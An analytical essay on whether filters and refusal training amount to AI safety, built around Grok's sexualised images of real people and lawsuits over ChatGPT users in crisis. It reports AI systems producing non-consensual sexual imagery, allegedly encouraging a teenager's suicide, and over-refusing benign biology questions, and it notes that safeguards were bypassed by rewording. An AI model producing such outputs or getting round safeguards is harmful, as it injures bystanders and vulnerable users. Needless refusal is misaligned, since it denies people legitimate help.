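# Whether content filtering and refusal training count as safety for the people affected by AI

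## What filters and refusal training do, and whose safety is in question

Companies use two standard methods, content filtering and refusal training, to keep AI chatbots and image generators from producing harmful material. A content filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, which sorts its input into categories. It checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what it scores as harmful. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. When a company calls an AI product safe, these protections are often a large part of what it means.

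Critics object that AI also harms people who aren't using it, such as the workers who label its training data or the families who live beside its data centres. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "AI safety" means. The term can be defined narrowly, as preventing harmful content through filters and refusals, or broadly, as preventing or reducing any harm from building or using AI.

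### How a chat model gets its safety layers

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and it learns from the vicious pages too. Some developers filter this text. OpenAI runs classifiers over the training data of its GPT-5.6 models to reduce harmful and sensitive material. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label 10,000 samples of web text for risk, trained a small classifier on those labels, and used it to filter 600 billion tokens (word fragments). When they scored pages with two classifiers, they kept the higher score because they preferred to flag too much rather than too little.

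Models learn to refuse from example conversations, written by a person or another model, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. The developer trains the model to continue such conversations in the same way. Maini and colleagues generated their examples from the web pages with the worst risk scores. Their rules required the assistant to acknowledge the request without judging the person, say clearly that it cannot help, briefly explain why, offer an alternative where one exists, and stay respectful throughout. Developers usually add this material late in training, but Maini and colleagues included it from the start. Together with their other changes to the data, this reduced the share of attacks that drew harmful text from their small test model from 38.8% to 8.4%, but it also led to some extra refusals of harmless requests.

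No set of examples covers every request, so developers also train on preferences. People, or a model used in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to build a reward model, which can score any answer, and then adjusts the chat model until its answers score higher. If the raters prefer refusals over bomb recipes and full answers over needless refusals, the chat model learns to distinguish requests it should answer from those it should decline.

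That boundary is only a learned tendency, and a request worded oddly enough can get past it, so developers add a filter. Anthropic's original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), put one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is harmful and what is allowed. Because some answers look harmless on their own, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question while the model is still generating it. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so one that needs less screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

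### The threshold and its two errors

A classifier of this kind produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. The filter can make two kinds of error: false alarms, where it blocks something harmless, and misses, where it lets something harmful through. For any given classifier, lowering the threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier can reduce both. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their more compute-intensive classifier so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They made the lighter screen far more sensitive, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

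Where a company puts the threshold depends on how bad it thinks a miss would be. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 it blocked almost all questions about biology, on the ground that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of requests that are very probably harmless and that the filter blocks anyway. In August the company retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85%. The people who gain most include patients asking what a lab result means, which gives some idea of who had been paying for the margin. (Errors can also fall unequally on different languages and communities.)

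Anthropic had moved the other way in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the same model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found no single technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of exchanges. The figure does not measure what the system missed in ordinary use, or harms other than those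 weapons.

A more recent figure for misses comes from a method that flags conversations without blocking them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations just after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. A 1% rate means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, which is tolerable when a flag leads to a closer look but much less so when it leads to a refusal. Because misses are counted against another classifier's ratings, a harm that both systems overlook does not count as a miss.

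### A harmful request and a borderline one

Suppose a chatbot has all these layers and its filter covers weapons. A user asks how to make a bomb. The input scores far above the threshold, and the system blocks it before the model replies. If the user disguises the request enough to score below the threshold, it reaches the model, where refusal training should produce "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." If the model starts to answer anyway, the filter scores the text as it appears and can cut it off. Bomb instructions reach the user only when every layer fails on the same request. This is more likely than it sounds, because a disguise that defeats one layer may also help against the next.

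Borderline requests are harder. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks about the energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project, or building explosives. Researchers call such questions dual-use. A filter is likely to give this one a middling score, so the threshold determines whether it is blocked. If it gets through, the model has to handle it.

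Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put a technical question of this sort to o3, an OpenAI model with ordinary refusal training, in two wordings that asked for the same information. The model gave a full answer, with calculations and recommended parts, when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but flatly refused when it was worded a little more bluntly. It had learned to judge requests by how they sound, which is a poor guide to what the answer would let someone do.

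### From flat refusals to partial answers

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, and that OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, is to train on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the user. They call the method safe completions. It has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the second, each answer earns a reward

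r = h × s,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its compliance with OpenAI's content policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has *s* = 0. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way of reaching the same goal.

Because the designers multiplied the two scores, an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 earns 0, a curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a careful overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the overview. If the designers had added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would have earned 1, almost as much as the curt refusal's 1.1.

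On the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. The policy behind this is to judge whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, the model gives only a broad overview of commonly known methods when asked about car thieves' most effective tactics. It refuses to give even general information to a user who states an intention to do harm.

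Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the better evidence comes from a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, with a small loss on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Outside reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The failures also seem to be milder. On dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential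 for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Later work keeps more of the refusal but tries to make the response more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the refusal boundary where it was and steers the responses to refused requests towards explanation and constructive alternatives. Anthropic handles the same problem at the filter. It runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5.2, and when they block a request, a less capable model usually answers instead, and the user can see the switch. A user whose request is blocked by mistake therefore usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. Some blocked requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no reply.

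All of this improves the treatment of the person asking and of anyone a bad answer might hurt. But *s* in the formula is a property of a piece of text, so a harm that does not depend on the text cannot lower it.

### The affected people

The people affected by an AI system are all those whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it. They include its users, people depicted in its images, people judged using its scores, the workers who build and maintain it, and people who live near its facilities. The workers include data workers, whom companies pay to label, write or review the material used to make models and filters.

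Filters protect some people who are not users. If a chatbot declines to find a stranger's home address, the stranger benefits, and if a filter withholds help with a pathogen, it could protect a whole city. But filtering a chatbot's answers does not change the air around a power plant or the wages of people who label abusive content.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University convened in San Francisco in November 2024. The co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral as well as long-standing critics of the industry. They complain that discussions of AI safety concentrate on the people who use a system or see its output and neglect those whose lives its decisions affect. They compare this with car safety, where a standard can protect only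 the driver, or passengers too, including small children, or pedestrians as well. A bigger car may appeal to its buyer but be more dangerous to everyone else on the road. They also ask whether car safety should cover exhaust fumes, and acknowledge that the answer is not obvious.

### Three questions and one argument

The dispute over filtering runs together three questions that can have different answers:

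- Is filtering safety at all?
- Is it the whole of safety?
- May an institution that does only this tell the public that its system is safe?

Whether filtering counts as safety at all depends mostly on evidence about whether it prevents harm to anyone and how often it fails. Whether it is all of safety depends on how safety is defined. What an institution may tell the public also depends on how the public will understand it. For example, a car maker can truthfully advertise a good crash rating for occupants, but the unqualified claim "This car is safe" is broader, and someone who accepts the rating may still object to that claim.

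The critics' case is easiest to judge step by step. François and colleagues supply most of the material for it, but they do not draw the conclusion about public claims.

1. A system is safe only to the extent that building and using it does not harm people or the environment.
2. AI harms some people by routes other than the text or images a model puts out, for instance through pollution near data centres.
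3. Filters and refusals act only on what enters and leaves a model.
4. When an institution calls its system safe, the public takes the word in the sense of step 1.

Filters and refusals cannot make a system safe by themselves, and an institution that relies on them alone misleads the public when it calls its system safe.

Step 3 is close to true by definition, apart from the use of filters to clean training data. Step 2 is a factual claim that has to be checked case by case. The main disagreement is over steps 1 and 4. A defender of the narrow definition can reply that if "safety" covers both bomb recipes and exhaust fumes, engineers have nothing definite to test, that environmental and labour law already deal with pollution and pay, and that people who read that a chatbot is safe assume this refers to what it writes. Scholars have argued over step 1 at length. Step 4 gets less attention,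 although the charge of misleading the public depends on it. François and colleagues grant that narrow measures fit established ways of developing AI and may be a reasonable start for anyone who wants to reduce a specific risk quickly, but argue that such measures are poorly equipped to deal with other risks.

The argument also applies only to an institution that does nothing beyond filtering and refusal training, and the leading laboratories do more. They work on catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, and on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions and resist correction. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey from a research centre on AI governance, lists five safeguards that developers use: filtering training data, later training of the model, monitoring, controlling who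 gets access, and testing before release. Anthropic has maintained a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks since 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations, and states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The narrow definition therefore describes only one practice within the field. But none of this additional work is aimed at the data worker or the neighbour of a power plant, so it answers the critics only in part.

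### Four questions for each case

Arguments at this level of generality settle little, because "AI harm" covers events with almost nothing in common. Four questions help to sort them.

An AI system may harm a user, a bystander, a worker or a neighbour, and sometimes several of these at once.

Filtering can only reduce harms that pass through a model's output, such as a threatening message. Better filtering would not reduce noise from a data centre.

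**Could a filter or a refusal have stopped the harm?** An output can cause harm even if no ordinary content filter would catch it. François and colleagues mention hospital transcription tools that inserted imaginary treatments into patients' records. A filter for hate, sex or violence would miss these errors, but one that checks text against source documents might catch them. Answering the question therefore requires specifying the filter, its threshold, and what else it would have blocked.

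**Which law or public body dealt with the harm?** If a regulator or court already handles a harm well, defenders of a narrow definition of "safety" can argue that people lose little when the definition excludes it. That argument is much weaker if nobody handled the harm or if help took years to arrive.

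## Grok's sexualised images of real people

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users could tag Grok's public account on X, point it to somebody's photo and ask for a change in ordinary words. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, without the consent of the person in it.

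Grok's editing feature launched on 29 December, according to *The Independent*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in a *New York Times* analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that requests surged two days later, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From 31 December to 8 January, Grok's account posted about 4.4 million images, roughly fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

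*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok typically refused to produce nudity but complied when users asked for the subject of a photo to be shown in revealing clothes. xAI's written policy prohibited sexualising children, but Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published pictures of minors in minimal clothing.

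### How many images

The published figures are estimates from samples, and they measure different things. Conger and colleagues took their total for Grok's posts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualised images of women.

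The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about 11 days. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably showed children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, those counts give an estimated 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

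Part of the gap comes from definitions. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also didn't consider what users had requested, so its 3 million includes invented people as well as altered photographs, as Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample doesn't support that claim, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and a picture can meet CCDH's definition without meeting a legal one.

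Two other counts suggest that the order of magnitude is right. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that, of more than 20,000 images, 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these gives about 43%, very close to the *Times* figure. The researcher Genevieve Oh watched Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). None of these counts shows how many different people Grok depicted, or how many had agreed to it.

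### Why this case favours filtering

Many of the women had accounts on X, but they were not the ones using Grok when it harmed them, so they could not protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot or wording requests more carefully. The picture itself humiliated them, and it became public as soon as Grok posted it. A filter that blocked the picture before it was posted would have prevented this, whereas any later remedy comes after strangers have seen it. If safety means protecting the people affected by AI, such a filter seems to count.

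There is also fair evidence that a filter would have worked. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 requests that users made in a single hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR concludes that X could have blocked such phrases quickly without much effect on other uses. However, CIR collected the requests partly by keyword, which tends to find repetitive wording. It also didn't measure how many harmless requests this block would have caught.

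The counts are better evidence, because outsiders made them with classifiers. The *Times* article links to an openly available object detector and to OpenAI's moderation tool, and AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge ages. If newspapers and non-profits could sort these pictures after Grok had posted them, xAI could have run similar classifiers beforehand. It would also have had the original photograph and the request, which the outsiders lacked.

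CIR adds that there was far less visible abuse of ChatGPT, which filters unsafe prompts, and of Google's Nano Banana image generator, which prohibits sexually explicit content. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because neither tool posts its pictures to a social network, so abuse would be less visible even if the safeguards didn't work.

A filter cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, so it cannot distinguish a woman trying a swimsuit on her own picture from a stranger doing it to her. The workable rule is to block both. Some users lose a harmless amusement, and a swimwear shop might have to use other software. This loss seems small compared with that of the patients whose questions about lab results Anthropic's biology filter blocked, and that justifies a low threshold for blocking.

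### What the restrictions achieved

X added its restrictions in two steps. On 8 January (some reports say the 9th), it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. CIR objected that abuse had become a paid feature, but also saw an advantage in that paying users are easier to trace and ban.

On 14 January X stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying users, according to DW. It also blocked all users from generating images of real people in such clothing in places where the law forbids it (geoblocking). The geoblock depends on the user's location, so it does not protect a woman in a country with a strict law from a user in a country without one.

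Conger and colleagues found that the public account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Gizmodo noted that the new rules differed between the @Grok account and the Grok tab on X. The rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse material, had found that people used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Yet when X announced the restrictions, it said it remained committed to "making X a safe platform for everyone".

 

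Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that nine journalists tested the chatbot with a series of prompts after the new curbs. Its public account produced fewer sexualised images than before, but the chatbot still made them, even after warnings that the subjects did not consent, were vulnerable or would be humiliated. According to Particle.news' summary of the tests, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. These samples are too small to establish that it had improved. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so refusal was technically possible.

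In June, *Wired* still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The restrictions therefore seem to have had much more effect on the public account, where X applied them, than elsewhere.

### What a filter leaves undone

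A filter on new images does not remove existing ones. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, a day after the second round of restrictions. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it. Fortune (2026) reported that many victims said X had not answered their reports. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed the restrictions but objected that protection still came only after the abuse.

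A filter also doesn't compensate anyone or identify the people who made the requests. CIR found full or partial location data for many of the most prolific accounts, some of them in countries where sharing such images is a crime. It is up to the platform and the police to follow that up. Victims can also sue, and Vergnolle cites a complaint that accuses xAI of failing to install "industry-standard guardrails". SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to Clubic.

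xAI also chose to make the feature public. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, although a still image takes less effort than a video. Other X users could see the images, and the copied wording in CIR's sample suggests that users learned from one another what to ask for. xAI could have kept the results private or let people edit only photos they had posted themselves, but these are design choices separate from where a filter's threshold is set.

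A company that builds such a feature and then filters it arguably deserves limited credit, but leaving the filter out was also a product decision. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess, and cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If Vergnolle is right, the case counts against xAI more than against filtering. Fedorczyk (2026) concludes in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* that developers should build safeguards in from the start.

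### What the regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, protected people from it and took it down quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

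In February, however, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. The same image could therefore fall under the Act on X but not in the standalone service. Other laws partly filled this gap. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also opened its own investigation into X and xAI, which covers whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

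On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken the law and promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In them, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". This approach covers children as possible viewers but not the children in the images, who may never have opened X. The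 Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok in January, and authorities in India and the United States opened inquiries. X tightened its restrictions as this pressure grew, which suggests that governments influenced the filter long before any of the main investigations produced a ruling.

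### The four questions

The people harmed were bystanders, mostly women, and some were children. The harm came from Grok's output, unlike any harm from the exhaust of the turbines that power the same company's data centre.

A filter could have stopped many of these images if it had blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing or sexual poses, and had worked on Grok's app and website as well as on X. Determined users would still have found some ways round it: on 9 January, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to identify two workarounds already in use. The filter would also have stopped people from making such edits to pictures of themselves.

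Several public bodies had powers to address the harm and began to act within weeks. But Ofcom was still investigating in October and the Commission in December, so the victims' earliest protection on X came from the company's belated restrictions.

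## Lawsuits over ChatGPT users in mental crisis

A picture from Grok could humiliate someone as soon as it appeared. The families suing OpenAI describe a slower harm, in which a person talks to ChatGPT for months, comes to depend on it and gets worse. The person harmed is usually the user, and much of the text is something no filter would normally block.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam, a high-school student in California, had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The central allegation in the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, is that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. OpenAI disputes this.

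According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and then about suicide. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. The family alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note.

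### Flags that stopped nothing

OpenAI's automated moderation scored each message and image for self-harm. According to Edelson PC, it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. A photograph that Adam uploaded on his last night scored 0% for self-harm, although the family argues that months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

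None of these flags ended a conversation. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books, and they allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations as well as single messages. If OpenAI had blocked only messages that scored above 90%, it would have stopped 23 messages over several months. The steady rise in flags was a clearer warning than most of the individual scores, but according to the family, the system did not respond to it.

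In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The company called his death a tragedy but wrote that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". It added that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* describes a further defence based on Section 230, the American law that shields online services from many claims over content that other people provide. In *Our approach to mental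 health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

Adam's history matters a good deal to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but less to whether the safeguards worked, because the safeguards are for people who already have suicidal thoughts. The same is true of the workaround, because if OpenAI is right about it, a distressed 16-year-old was able to get past them.

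In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case with 11 others to be handled together, over the Raines' objection. His order, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to coordinate them. The order is procedural and makes no finding about fault. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question, according to the title and summary of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

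### Why single messages mislead

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledges that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. A plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of intimate messages, its own earlier replies may influence it more than its refusal training.

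OpenAI's tests seem to have had the same weakness. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on instructions for self-harm in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Edelson PC takes both figures from the documentation for GPT-5, a later model. The second test may also have used harder questions, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop.

A model could pass every test that checks one message at a time and still do some of what the families describe. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". No self-harm classifier should flag that sentence, but its effect depends on who is reading it and how many similar ones came before.

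One flattering reply does little damage, but someone who gets hundreds of them may stop hearing any disagreement. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity could reinforce the delusion without giving any forbidden information.

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) helped to file a suit concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the lawyers, had no history of mental illness. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him over three months that life was suffering. If that description is right, a filter would have found little to block, and blocking the subject altogether would stop all teenagers from discussing philosophers such as Schopenhauer.

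### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though some users fall into more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

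OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the estimates a lot. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway. But based on these figures, a safeguard that fails in 1% of such cases fails thousands of people a week.

Signs of suicidal thinking are also hard to detect accurately because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that they appear in 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million. A classifier that caught all 500 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 10,500 messages, and fewer than one in 20 of those would contain signs of suicidal thinking. If OpenAI ended every flagged conversation, it would mostly cut off people who were in no danger, and it might leave the few people in danger without support.

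### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said apply safety rules more consistently. OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. The Raines' lawyers objected that the controls were optional and that a *Washington Post* reporter had bypassed them within minutes. They also alleged that the controls did not alert parents when a child talked about suicide. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), parents were receiving safety notifications, and the company was preparing to let adults name a trusted person to be alerted.

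OpenAI has also worked on predicting which users are minors, according to Tech Digest. Such a prediction might have added little in Adam's case, because the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded his age.

The evidence about the new training is better. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI write ideal answers and rate the chatbot's replies. After the October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm in live traffic fell short of its standard 65% less often. In difficult conversations about suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In a separate test of long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail, OpenAI's latest models stayed above 95% reliability.

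These results are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so what counts as a good answer is partly in dispute. The tests also measure only replies, not whether fewer users came to harm.

A later change directly addresses the problem of judging messages one at a time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time so that ChatGPT can take them into account when the user starts a new chat. The May update raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many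 failures remain. A 50% rise could take a model from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries don't seem to have made everyday chats worse, since users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

### Do the suits attack the design or the safety claims?

The private suits mainly attack ChatGPT's design. In papers accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court order, lawyers for the families who sought coordination allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous as built, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing and failed to warn users. The Raines also bring design and warning claims, plus one under California's unfair competition law. Their amended complaint accuses OpenAI of "intentional misconduct", where the original alleged "reckless indifference", according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

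In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its lawsuit challenges both ChatGPT's design and the company's statements about it. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists consumer-protection, product liability and tort claims. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, among other orders. PPC Land reports that the disputed statements include a LinkedIn advertisement that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections".

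On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and found that they share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also object to the design of some models, citing their flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependence. A second set of claims concerns children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

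Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, stated the main charge: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls.

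These suits could show how a court thinks the public understands the word "safe", but the states don't need a broad definition to win. Encouraging suicide is harmful content even under the narrow definition, and a parent who reads about "always-on" protections presumably expects them to keep working throughout a long conversation.

### Poor execution or a design that seeks engagement

OpenAI treats its safeguards as usually effective and the failures as gaps that better training can close. Its own results give this view some support. In its automated tests on difficult conversations that showed emotional reliance, the previous version of GPT-5 scored 50% and the retrained version scored 97%. If that improvement carries over to ordinary use, a chatbot can stay helpful without encouraging people to replace their friends with it. The company also denies that it tries to hold people's attention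 or measures success by time spent.

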